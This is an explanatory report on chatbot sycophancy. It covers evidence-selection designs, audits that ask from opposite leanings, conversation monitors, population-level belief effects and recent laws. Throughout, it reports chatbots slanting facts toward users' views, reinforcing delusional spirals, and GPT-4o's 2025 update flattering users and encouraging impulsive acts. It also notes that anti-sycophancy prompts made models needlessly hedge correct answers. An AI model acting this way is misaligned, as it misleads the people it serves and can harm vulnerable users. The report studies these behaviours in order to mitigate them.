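In balanced sampling, the system collects evidence with a neutral search, then chooses which facts to report by a rule that doesn't depend on the user's view. It could pick items at random, give equal space to each side, or describe everything it found.

The choice of rule matters because giving both sides equal space can create false balance. Suppose a search about the flu shot finds ten independent items of equal strength, nine reassuring and one alarming. With the evidence weights used earlier, a user who starts out 50% sure that the vaccine is dangerous should end up about 4% sure. A reply with one item from each side would leave her at 50%. For a user who trusts the vaccine, this balanced reply is worse than a sycophantic one, which would give her a reassuring item.

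Picking items at random represents each side in proportion to its evidence on average, but short replies will vary. If the chatbot reported two of the ten items, one reply in five would include the alarming one and leave the user at 50%. Also telling the user that the items split nine to one would correct this, if the items really were independent and equally strong.

Random selection has been tested on people's beliefs only once, in the number puzzle, where it worked much better than the default chatbot's choices. But the players did not have to judge which examples were more reliable, as people would with studies of vaccine safety.

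A developer could keep the search and selection independent of the user's opinion by giving both tasks to a second model that has not seen that opinion. The closest test is the two-model version of rephrasing, which measured only outputs. In a long conversation, the developer would have to withhold more than the user's latest statement, because earlier messages and a stored profile can also reveal what the user thinks.

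The second model would still need the facts of the user's situation, and people often mix these with their own interpretation. In *DLawBench* (2026), a test of AI legal advice over several turns, models took the client's version of events as the premise of their analysis and then used their legal knowledge to support it. In the test, this shows up as a final memo that covers the client's facts well but corrects the disputed ones poorly. Turning the client's opinion into a question would not solve the problem, because the model would still have only one side's account.

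### Several voices in one interface

In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) propose another design, chat windows in which different personas respond side by side. Their mock-up has a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher. The paper is a review and a proposal with no experiment, and they acknowledge that researchers know very little about how people would use such an interface over time.

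The paper describes an experiment by Song and colleagues (2025) in which several AI agents shifted participants' opinions on subjects such as self-driving cars more than a single agent did. Younger and less educated people were more susceptible. A larger shift is not necessarily an improvement, because agents that all lean the same way can pressure the user to conform.

Extra voices may also add little independent evidence. The personas typically run on the same model and may share its memory of the conversation, so they could all have access to the user's opinion. Suppose that three of them give the flu-shot user an alarming fact and the Skeptic gives her a reassuring one. If she treats the four as independent and impartial, this seemingly balanced set of replies raises her belief that the vaccine is dangerous from 50% to 69%, whereas a single alarming reply would raise it to 60%.

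Users who choose the personas may invite only the disagreement they find comfortable, which gives their opinions another way to influence the evidence. The personas may also be unstable. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues cite research finding that a model's assigned persona can drift significantly within about eight turns, so a model assigned the Skeptic persona might not remain sceptical.

They also describe a design that asks users to commit to a position before it shows them counterarguments. This guarantees that users see some opposing arguments, but the evidence they see still depends on their opinion. In the number puzzle, contradicting examples helped less than random ones.

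### Monitoring the whole conversation

Choosing evidence well in each reply may not prevent slow drift over a conversation, and most tests would miss that drift. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots reinforce emotional attachment over many turns, notes that sycophancy benchmarks mostly use a single turn. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the similar practice of grading a model's response to one isolated crisis message. The study followed 15 models over 30 days of escalating delusions, and four evaluators assessed the replies. It found four patterns in how the models' behaviour developed, each of which could cause harm in a different way.

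One possible warning sign is a change in what the model assumes about the user. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) had models state these assumptions at different points in eight real transcripts, each more than 500 turns long, from six people severely harmed by delusional spirals. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the assumptions that the researchers expected to encourage sycophancy became significantly stronger as the conversations went on. Because all eight transcripts came from people who had been harmed, they can't show whether the same thing happens in ordinary long conversations.

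AI Nexus Daily's *Chatbots Need Guardrails to Prevent Delusions and Psychosis* (2026) describes SHIELD, a system that uses a special prompt to detect risky language patterns, such as emotional overattachment and encouragement of social isolation. In trials, it reduced concerning content by 50–79%. Another proposed system, EmoAgent, checks for signs of distress and sends corrective feedback to the chatbot. The psychiatric researcher Søren Dinesen Østergaard told the outlet that distinguishing early delusional content from normal correspondence "will be extremely difficult" in practice, since even clinical experts struggle to do so.

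These results describe what chatbots write or assume, so they do not show that monitoring kept anyone from forming a false belief. To test that, researchers would have to periodically ask users how confident they are in a claim, and compare the answers from monitored and unmonitored conversations.

A monitor could check how the chatbot selects evidence instead of diagnosing the user. Suppose that 40% of the items a system finds about the flu shot are alarming and that each reply reports one item. A single alarming reply would not show bias. But if the selection ignored the user's opinion, nine or more of ten replies would be alarming in only about one conversation in 600. After such a run, the system could show the user what it had left out. A false alarm would do little harm, since it would only add accurate facts. The monitor would need the system's search records, much as DISARM needed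 the chatbot's own plan for each reply.

Tracking someone's beliefs over weeks also intrudes on her privacy. The records could reveal her health worries, politics or religion, and a company could use them to influence her as well as to protect her. Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* covers the proposal to filter conversations for delusional spirals, which privacy concerns could hinder. A tally of reported and omitted evidence would require less personal information than a history of her beliefs, although its subject could still be sensitive.

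### Asking from opposite leanings

Outsiders can test independence without seeing the search records. They ask the same question in many new conversations, with the user leaning one way in half of them and the other way in the rest, and compare the facts in the replies. In the flu-shot case, one user would first say that she doubts the vaccine and the other that she trusts it, and both would then ask what the evidence shows about its safety.

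The table shows what the testers would find if 40% of the available items were alarming and each reply reported one item. The middle rows follow from the model of Chandra and colleagues, in which a chatbot is sycophantic in a share π of its replies and chooses from *k* facts.

| Chatbot | Alarming replies to the doubting user | Alarming replies to the trusting user | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects without regard to opinion | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
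| Sycophantic half the time, two facts | 52% | 28% | 24 points |
| Always sycophantic, two facts | 64% | 16% | 48 points |
| Always sycophantic, ten facts | 99% | 0% | 99 points |
| Hides most alarming facts from everyone | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

The gap equals π × (1 − 0.6^*k* − 0.4^*k*). With ten facts, the term in brackets is close to 1, so the gap estimates π directly. The mathematical models lack a sycophancy rate for selected facts, and a test of this kind could supply it.

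The chatbot in the last row has no gap but still misleads people, because it gives everyone the same slanted selection. So testers must also compare the replies with an independently collected list of evidence. To pass, the chatbot would have to report alarming items about 40% of the time to both users.

Testers could reliably detect a gap of 24 points with 100 conversations from each side, but they would need about 1,500 from each side to detect a gap of five points. They should convey the user's leaning in several ways, such as an opening statement, a stored profile or fifty earlier messages. They should also test the app that the public uses, since GPT-4o behaved differently in the app than through the API. Testers would have to compare the order and wording of facts separately, because counting the facts would not detect a slant in either.

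Dubois and colleagues' prompts already include pairs that affirm and deny the same claim, but their main comparisons average over the two versions. *DLawBench* explains that testing one side is not enough, since a legal consultation can appear successful simply because the advice addresses the client's concerns and sounds helpful.

### Keeping the chatbot open to correction

A chatbot could pass the opposite-leanings test by ignoring everything its users told it. That would be a serious loss, since users often have information that the model lacks.

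The instructions against sycophancy that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested made models defer less to users, but also less to reliable sources. The two drops were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the most capable models and 0.90 for open models, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

The researchers found the same connection inside two small open models. They set to zero 1,000 of the numerical weights that most strongly supported sycophantic answers, about one in ten million. Sycophancy fell and general abilities hardly changed, but the models also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools. A separate search for the weights that supported updating on reliable sources found about a third of the same 1,000. Repeating the original search with different examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so the two behaviours depend on some, but not all, of the same weights.

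Instructions against sycophancy can also make a model too hesitant. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) gave models questions along with a user's mistaken belief. An instruction not to be sycophantic reduced by up to 6.5 percentage points the rate at which correct answers became wrong. But when DeepSeek and Doubao answered without step-by-step reasoning, the instruction turned about a fifth of their correct answers into expressions of uncertainty. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that measures against sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to update.

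This trade-off is most serious for methods that make a model give less weight to everything the user writes. A system that selects evidence separately can avoid this by removing only the user's opinion and keeping her facts. If she mentions a past allergic reaction to a vaccine, the search should take that into account, but not her belief that vaccines are dangerous. Researchers have not yet shown that a model can reliably separate facts from opinions in a long, emotional message.

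The opposite-leanings test could also check whether a system has merely become stubborn. Testers would add the same strong new evidence, such as a doctor's report of an allergy, to both users' messages. A good system would change its advice to both users in the same direction, while a stubborn one would change neither reply.

### What neutrality costs users

People may not welcome a less sycophantic chatbot. The studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* compared sycophantic and neutral assistants running on the same version of GPT-4o. For each neutral reply, the model answered without instructions to take a side, and a second pass removed any remaining validation.

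In one study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two assistants. Those who used the sycophantic one reported more emotional support (*d* = 0.54) and more recognition of their strengths (*d* = 0.73). The two groups did not clearly differ in the practical advice and new perspectives they reported.

Another study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Each used a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or none. Those with the sycophantic assistant found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than those with the neutral one, but they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Dropout rates did not differ significantly between groups, but participants were paid to stay, so this is weak evidence about whether customers would leave a neutral product.

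These studies give only limited evidence that a neutral assistant protects against overconfidence. People reported more certainty about what to do after a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant than after one with the neutral assistant (*d* = 0.39). Over the three weeks, however, the two groups felt about equally certain of their views, and only the challenging assistant left people less certain than the sycophantic one did. One reason may be that removing validation does not supply missing facts. Because the studies concerned personal dilemmas, they can't show whether either assistant made anyone's factual beliefs more accurate.

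A safeguard that overrides what users want can also be criticized as paternalistic. In a further study, 500 people tried all three assistants without labels, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the assistant they would most like to continue with. They were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Offering a choice of styles would therefore leave many people with a sycophantic assistant.

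The objection is stronger against removing warmth than against changing how a chatbot selects facts. Someone who asks for comfort after a breakup knows she is getting comfort, whereas someone who asks about a vaccine and receives only alarming facts has not knowingly chosen a partial answer. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, one-sided facts changed attitudes more than validation did, so a chatbot might be able to stay warm without distorting beliefs much if it chose its evidence independently.

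None of the three assistants combined deliberate validation with independently selected evidence, so the studies do not show whether people would like such a chatbot or form more accurate beliefs with it. Building one may be difficult, since the researchers cite work showing that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Dubois and colleagues suggest letting people opt out of rephrasing when they explicitly want reassurance. A developer could similarly let users choose a gentler tone without changing which facts the chatbot reports.

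## Models of beliefs across whole populations

A chatbot that chose its evidence without regard to the user's opinion would treat people on both sides of a question alike, but it would also repeat any mistake with all of them. Tests of single conversations miss this problem because the effect on a population is not simply the sum of the effects on individuals.

Effects on individuals can also be a poor guide to effects on a population for other reasons. The average opinion can stay the same while opinions spread out, as in Batista and Griffiths' derivation. Harms too rare to show up in an experiment can still affect many people among a billion users. People also pass beliefs on. If every two misled people convince one more, on average, and those newly convinced do the same, the total eventually doubles, and the extra cases include people who have never used a chatbot. Most models of delusional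 spirals leave out this spread between people, but *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) models people who respond both to a chatbot and to those around them.

### Protecting individuals or shifting the whole distribution

Public health researchers have long faced a similar problem. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, Rose (1985) distinguished the causes of individual cases of a disease from those of its overall rate. Blood pressure varied among London civil servants and among Kenyan nomads, probably for similar, mainly genetic reasons. But the whole distribution was higher in London, and comparing one civil servant with another would not explain why. Rose pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, such comparisons would make lung cancer look like a genetic disease.

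Research on chatbots could make the same mistake. If nearly everyone uses a sycophantic chatbot, comparing users who spiral with those who don't will mainly show what makes people susceptible, such as an earlier mental illness. To find out how much sycophancy contributes, researchers would have to compare populations or periods in which chatbots behaved differently.

Rose described two strategies for prevention. The high-risk strategy finds the most susceptible people and protects them, while the population strategy reduces everyone's exposure. The high-risk strategy can miss most cases. In the data he used, mothers under 30 had the lowest risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, but they had 51% of the affected babies because they accounted for 78% of births. Mothers aged 40 or over had 13% of the affected babies.

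Under the population strategy, a measure can do a population much good while offering each person very little, a weakness Rose called the prevention paradox. Even a small side effect can outweigh so small a benefit. In one trial, a cholesterol-lowering drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, although fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 a year. Rose considered it safer to remove a harmful exposure than to add a new treatment. Reducing sycophancy looks like removing an exposure, but it can also have side effects. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad instructed models to defer less to users, the models also accepted fewer valid corrections.

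Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease* illustrates Rose's distinction with dirty water. Studying why one child in a village falls ill and another does not may lead to advice about boiling water, whereas studying why one village has more illness than another may lead engineers to build a clean supply. Warning users about a chatbot's sycophancy is like advising villagers to boil water, because the chatbot stays the same and each user has to protect herself.

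*The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) draws a related distinction between policies that help individuals make better choices (the i-frame) and policies that change the rules and institutions around them (the s-frame). The distinction depends on how a measure works, not how many people it reaches, so a warning label on every chatbot would still belong to the i-frame.

Chater and Loewenstein once favoured individual-level measures but now think that focusing on them was a mistake. They cite an analysis of 126 trials by two American government units, covering 23 million people. Small changes to how officials presented choices had an average effect of 1.4%, compared with 8.7% in studies published in academic journals. They also worry that such measures weaken support for larger reforms. In one set of experiments, people who learned of a plan to enrol households in green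 energy by default became less supportive of a carbon tax. Support rose again when they learned how little the plan would achieve. Similarly, a company that adds a sycophancy label might face less pressure to change its model. However, a review that Chater and Loewenstein cite found only small effects on policy support. They add that system-level policies aren't inherently better and that many fail or backfire.

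### An illustrative comparison: a warning or a small cut for everyone

This illustrative calculation uses the model of Chandra and colleagues, in which a naive user starts undecided and talks to a factual chatbot with ten facts to choose from. The chatbot is sycophantic in a quarter of its replies, about the rate implied by Conlon and Schwardmann's transcripts. If the conversation has no time limit, 12.9% of such users become 99% sure of the falsehood at some point.

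One safeguard slightly reduces the sycophancy rate for everyone. The other is a warning that has no effect on most users, but those who heed it become informed users, whose risk is about 1%. The last two columns show how many people would have to heed the warning for it to prevent as many cases as the reduction in sycophancy.

| Starting sycophancy rate | Misled with no safeguard | Misled after a cut of a tenth | Misled after a cut of a fifth | Share heeding a warning that equals a cut of a tenth | Share that equals a cut of a fifth |
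|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.9% | 11.0% | 9.1% | 17% | 33% |
| 100% | 49% | 46% | 43% | 6% | 12% |

At a starting rate of 25%, the warning works better than a cut of a tenth if more than about one user in six heeds it. The experiments do not establish whether that many would. The sycophancy banner had about an eighth of the effect of replacing an endorsing chatbot with a critical one. If that meant one user in eight heeded it, the warning would leave about 114,000 people per million misled, compared with 110,000 after the cut. But in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warnings reduced the AI's influence by about 46%. If 46% of users heeded a warning about sycophancy, about 75,000 would be misled, far fewer than after even a cut of a fifth. However, those warnings were about an AI that argued for an assigned side, not a sycophantic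 one.

The result also depends on who heeds the warning. Rose observed that the people who respond to health screening are often those least at risk. If the users who heeded the warning had half the average risk, more than a third of all users would have to heed it to match a cut of a tenth.

The warning does better when the chatbot is extremely sycophantic. A chatbot that almost always agrees will still confirm most false beliefs after a small cut in sycophancy, so a warning that only 6% of users heeded would prevent as many cases as the cut. At moderate rates, a small cut lets the evidence move users towards the truth in more conversations. The calculation assumes that people who heed the warning understand how the chatbot selects facts, which a general label would not tell them. A company could also use both safeguards, since neither prevents the other from working.

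### Many people reacting to one AI verdict

When people can see how others reacted, one AI system can influence both a person's own judgement and the judgements of others she looks to for confirmation. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this effect for a social media platform where an AI labels news stories as true or false. Users judge a story one after another. Each user has a private impression, which is right with probability *q*, and sees the AI's verdict, which is right with probability α. She also sees earlier users' judgements, but not their private impressions, and combines all this information using Bayes' rule.

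Suppose that *q* is 70%, α is 85%, and the AI labels a false story as true. The first user has the impression that the story is false, which on its own puts the odds at 7 to 3 against it. The AI's verdict on its own puts them at 17 to 3 in favour. Combined, the odds are 17 to 7 in favour, so she calls the story true. The second user knows that she would have done so whatever her impression was, so he learns nothing from her judgement and makes the same calculation. Every later user does the same, and they all repeat the AI's mistake even though most of them privately had the right impression.

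After ten users have called the story true, an observer who mistook them for ten independent witnesses would put the odds that it is true at almost 4,800 to 1. The correct odds are still 17 to 3, because all ten users repeated the AI's verdict. Under the model's assumptions, users do this whenever the AI is at least as accurate as a single user's impression.

With a weaker AI, the crowd can correct the AI's mistakes but can also go wrong when the AI is right. With *q* at 70% and α between 50% and 70%, the crowd settles on the truth 89% of the time when the AI is right and 62% of the time when it is wrong. With a stronger AI, these figures are 100% and 0%. Changing the AI's accuracy, or users' trust in it, can move the crowd from one pair of figures to the other but cannot combine the 100% with the 62%. Following the AI makes the crowd more accurate overall only if the AI is right more than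 about 84.5% of the time. If spreading a falsehood is twice as bad as missing a truth, that threshold rises to 92%.

Users rely on an AI according to how accurate they believe it is. In simulations of an AI that was right 55% of the time, crowds that knew its accuracy reached the truth roughly 77% of the time, while crowds that overtrusted it did so only 55% of the time.

Lu and colleagues compared their model with data from an earlier experiment in which 480 groups of 11 people judged news stories. The AI judged about 75% of the stories correctly, while people's first impressions were correct 51.5% of the time. Ideal reasoners who knew these figures would always have followed the AI. When participants formed their own impression first, they gave the AI's verdict on average about half as much weight as that impression, but more than three times as much weight as another person's judgement.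 About a fifth of them gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression.

Without the AI, the majority was right in about 54% of groups. With the AI's shared verdict, the majority was right in 71% of groups when the AI was right, but in only 33–38% when it was wrong. Because the AI was right three-quarters of the time, the shared verdict raised the majority's overall accuracy to about 62%, but it also made the AI's errors harder to correct.

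Lu and colleagues propose three remedies, none of which has been tested on people. One of them, provenance disclosure, would show readers which judgements might depend on the AI's verdict. Lu and colleagues argue for it from their mathematical results and did not simulate it. Disclosure could stop readers from mistaking ten repetitions of the AI's verdict for ten independent judgements, but it would not recover the private impressions that users never expressed.

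They did simulate the other two remedies, in groups of 60 users. In the most realistic version, 40% of users gave the AI too much weight and the rest gave it too little. When the AI was right 85% of the time and everyone saw the same verdict, the group reached the truth in 85% of cases overall but only 19% of those where the AI was wrong. Giving each user a separate AI verdict raised both figures to 99%. With an AI that was right 60% of the time, separate verdicts raised the group's overall accuracy from 77% to 88%.

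Agreement tends to form more slowly when the AI is wrong, because people's impressions contradict it. Under expert review, if agreement takes too long, the platform calls in an expert, who is always right in the simulation. This helped least when people trusted the AI too much. In the mixed crowd with the stronger AI, the platform called in an expert for only 13% of groups, because the users who overtrusted the AI usually agreed with it at once. When the AI was wrong, this crowd reached the truth in 31% of cases, up from 19%.

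The results for separate verdicts depend on the verdicts' errors being independent. Sixty independent verdicts that are each 85% accurate contain almost enough information to settle any question. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of different AI models. At that correlation, averaging any number of models gives no more information than about 1.3 independent models would.

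### Models that learn from the people they influence

In the cascade model, the AI's verdict comes from outside the crowd. But real AI models learn partly from what people write and which replies they prefer, so an error could pass from a model to its users and back. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop reduces the diversity of beliefs and can make false beliefs permanent.

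In their formal model, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements. The AI combines everyone's estimates, giving each person's confidence a weight of λ₁, and reports the result to all of them. They give the AI's confidence a weight of λ₂ and treat its report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own beliefs. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and the AI then learns from their inflated confidence. Each trip around the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by

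(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this is greater than 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. The earliest estimates then dominate permanently, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never converges on the true value. If it is 1 or less, the group always converges on that value. With 100 people, lock-in requires only that both weights exceed 0.1. Lock-in is still not inevitable among a billion users, because people tend to give each individual's opinion less weight in a larger group.

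The theorem counts any value other than the exact truth as false. If 100 people make independent errors, the average of their first measurements is about ten times as accurate as a single measurement, so the group could lock in an answer that is nearly right. The danger is greater when the early errors are shared, for example because everyone read the same mistaken report. Averaging would not remove that error, and later evidence would carry too little weight to correct it.

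Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people and an authority that summarised their opinions and reported back to them. On all four topics, which included whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions converged near one end of the scale. These topics have no agreed right answer, so the simulation shows a loss of diversity but not the spread of a falsehood.

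Their real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website. They measured the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. This diversity fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of diversity pointed to a decline after such switches, but only two results were statistically significant.

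This is weak evidence for the loop. People can write about fewer subjects without changing their beliefs. They may also use a new version differently, or it may steer conversations differently, even if it has learned nothing from earlier users. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge they don't know why diversity fell, and they call for randomised experiments with people.

Later studies have tested parts of the idea, but with theory or simulated agents instead of people. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) also had each AI agent reconsider its opinion alone, a control needed to interpret such simulations. The variance of opinions fell by 44% on average when agents worked alone and by 70–86% when they could see one another's views. Much of the loss of diversity therefore occurred without interaction, although interaction increased it.

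In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) tested whether a consensus lasts. They placed 30 agents, run by small language models, in a network and added permanent believers in a claim about the next day's temperature until the others adopted it. When they removed the permanent believers, the others kept the belief. The gap between the pressure needed to establish a consensus and the pressure needed to keep it was largest for the least plausible claims. The agents never saw the actual temperature, so the experiment doesn't show whether contrary evidence would have changed their beliefs.

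People may behave differently from such agents. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six models with 391 people in the United Kingdom who read Reddit comments on three topics. The models took neutral positions more often than people did, and changed position more often but by smaller amounts. Their updates were faithful only if the researchers supplied each person's real starting opinion. Qiu and colleagues took their agents' initial beliefs from Reddit, which helps, but the agents generated every later opinion.

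### Drifting apart and being wrong together

A chatbot's sycophancy towards each user pushes people's beliefs apart, while using the same chatbot draws their beliefs together and can give them all the same error. Conlon and Schwardmann propose a model with both effects, in which the chatbot's answer shifts towards each user's leaning and also contains an error common to all users.

Suppose that 1,000 people estimate a quantity and each is typically off by 30 points, independently of the others. Their errors largely cancel, so the average of their estimates is off by only about one point. They then all consult a model that is off by five points and give its answer half the weight. Each person's typical error falls to about 15 points, but the group's average is now off by about 2.5 points because every estimate includes half of the model's error. In an experiment that measured only individual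 accuracy, this would look like a clear improvement. If the model is also sycophantic and shifts its answer ten points towards each user's leaning, and the two sides are equally large, the average stays the same but the two sides end up ten points further apart than they otherwise would. Removing the sycophancy would eliminate those extra ten points but not the shared error.

Qiu and colleagues argue that personalising the model would not solve the problem either, because it would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) reports a similar result in a simulation of writing styles. A measure of diversity fell from about 0.175 to 0.057 with one shared model, but stayed at 0.171 with full personalisation, in which each person's model learned only from that person. In a simulation of beliefs, the same method would keep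 opinions diverse without making any of them more accurate.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for personalized models. If 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% want careful qualifications, a model trained on the majority's preference serves the rest badly. She recognises the risk of filter bubbles and proposes limits that apply to everyone. Many of her examples concern style, such as formality, technical depth and length, rather than the facts a model reports.

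Style and substance may be hard to separate in practice. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) compared replies with and without personal information about the user. In debates, the personalised reply was more open to the user's opinion in about 70% of comparisons. Even basic demographic details had this effect, whereas adding neutral text did not.

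Some disagreement is useful to a group. In the cascade model, a user who gives more weight to her own impression is less likely to copy the AI, so her judgement still gives others new information. A safeguard designed only to reduce disagreement could remove that information.

Selecting items at random, independently for each user, could address both problems. In the earlier flu-shot example with nine reassuring items and one alarming one, a chatbot that reported the same two items to everyone could leave every undecided user at 50%. If it drew two items at random for each user, only a fifth of them would end up at 50% and the rest at 31%, and users who compared their answers could come closer to the 4% that all ten items justify. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) simulates a similar measure for research advice, in which the AI recommends a random option from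 the best tenth instead of the same option to everyone.

Correcting a search that finds the wrong ten items requires sources that do not share the same errors; random selection is not enough. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) supports this with a theoretical model in which no single global system can match specialised local ones on every subject. The model also suggests updating the AI slowly, because if it learns from its users' beliefs too quickly, no way of weighting those beliefs reliably improves what people learn.

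Audits would have to look for errors common to everyone, which the opposite-leanings test alone would miss, and for people moving to opposite extremes, which a measure of average belief would miss. They would also have to examine each subject separately. Ghosh and colleagues note that the same model may lean right on immigration and left on reproductive rights, so its errors could cancel out in an overall score.

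## Laws and company practices that reach all users

Auditing a chatbot's effect on a whole population requires company data and someone with the power to act on the findings. Laws can provide both. So far, most American chatbot laws have had narrower aims, such as making sure people are told they are talking to a machine, preventing suicide and protecting children. The newest also restrict flattery or sycophancy, but they are written to protect minors.

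### What laws and officials demand

The main American measures are two California laws, a New York law and a letter from 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of states and territories. The table groups their demands by whether they involve informing users, changing what the system does, or measuring and reporting what happens.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Telling users | Changing the system | Measuring and reporting |
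|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Notice that the chatbot is an AI | Suicide and self-harm protocol | Yearly count of crisis referrals, from July 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | Signed September 2026; main duties start July 2027 | AI notices and usage reminders for children | For children: less flattery, no memory by default, time limits | Risk assessments, audits, incident reports |
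| New York S9051 | Signed October 2026; takes effect January 2027 | No notice required | No flattery or sycophancy towards minors | No reports required |
| Attorneys general's letter | Sent December 2025; not binding | Warnings, and notices to people exposed to harmful replies | Recall procedures; safety decisions kept apart from revenue | Safety tests, outside audits |

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Companies must display a notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would take it for a human. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a banner of this kind and found no detectable effect. SB 243 does not address sycophancy or what users come to believe. New York's first companion chatbot law similarly requires recurring reminders and crisis referrals, according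 to Pluribus News' *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails*.

California's second law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI supported it. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with a child. A chatbot can select facts to suit a child's opinion without praising anyone, so this rule would not cover the flu-shot reply. A parallel bill, AB 2023, had broader wording. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, it would prohibit outputs including "excessively sycophantic responses."

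Other parts of SB 1119 may do more to prevent delusional spirals. By default, a chatbot may not carry a child's earlier conversations into new ones, and a child may use it for no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day. Companies that turn memory on by default for users aged 16 or 17 need controls on it, such as limits on long conversations or a way to stop it from reinforcing earlier exchanges on risky topics. Stored profiles made models more sycophantic in tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, so turning memory off could help. There may be a gap in protection for minors, because SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors and California laws normally take effect the following January, six months before the new safeguards start.

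The New York State Senate's S9051, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), bars features that "generate outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user", with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Despite its title, it applies to almost any chatbot that holds a continuing conversation, except those limited to purposes such as customer service.

The law does not define sycophancy, so a court could limit the word to fawning praise or extend it to the selective use of evidence. The state attorney general can issue rules to clarify it. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, said the law leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (quoted in Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

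Both states' laws could still change what adults see. In New York, a company must verify that users are adults before offering them the barred features, and it cannot rely on their word. In California, a company must determine users' ages or apply most of the child protections to everyone. A company that would rather not check ages could make its chatbot less sycophantic for all users. A company that does check ages could keep two versions, and an adult such as Allan Brooks would get the unrestricted one.

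The attorneys general made demands on behalf of all users. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists the 13 companies that received their letter, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and gives 16 January 2026 as the deadline for committing to changes. In the copy of the letter published by the Iowa Attorney General, the attorneys general argue that sycophantic and delusional outputs have also harmed people with no prior vulnerabilities.

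According to MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech*, the letter counts output as "delusional" if it is false or likely to mislead, so a misleading selection of true facts might qualify. The letter also asks companies to notify users who were exposed to potentially harmful replies. The notice could be more useful than a general warning because it would concern a particular conversation, but it would have to include the omitted facts to correct selective evidence.

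The letter has no legal force, but Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) explains that the attorneys general believe companies may be liable under existing state laws. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, including five whose attorneys general had signed the letter. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and that the chatbot can reinforce delusional thinking. Such cases can be expensive. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) notes that Meta had earlier agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

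China's internet regulator has also proposed rules that reach adults. Its December 2025 draft on human-like AI services required providers to watch for emotional dependence, remind users to take a break after two hours, and carry out a security assessment once a service had a million registered users. It also barred providers from using misleading information or emotional traps to induce unreasonable decisions. That ban could cover selective evidence, but only where the evidence led to an unreasonable decision.

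### One update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, a single decision by OpenAI made ChatGPT more sycophantic for everyone who used its standard model. The company explained what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, both published within a week of rolling back the change.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, newer data and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs* shows that the attorneys general later defined sycophancy in almost the same words.

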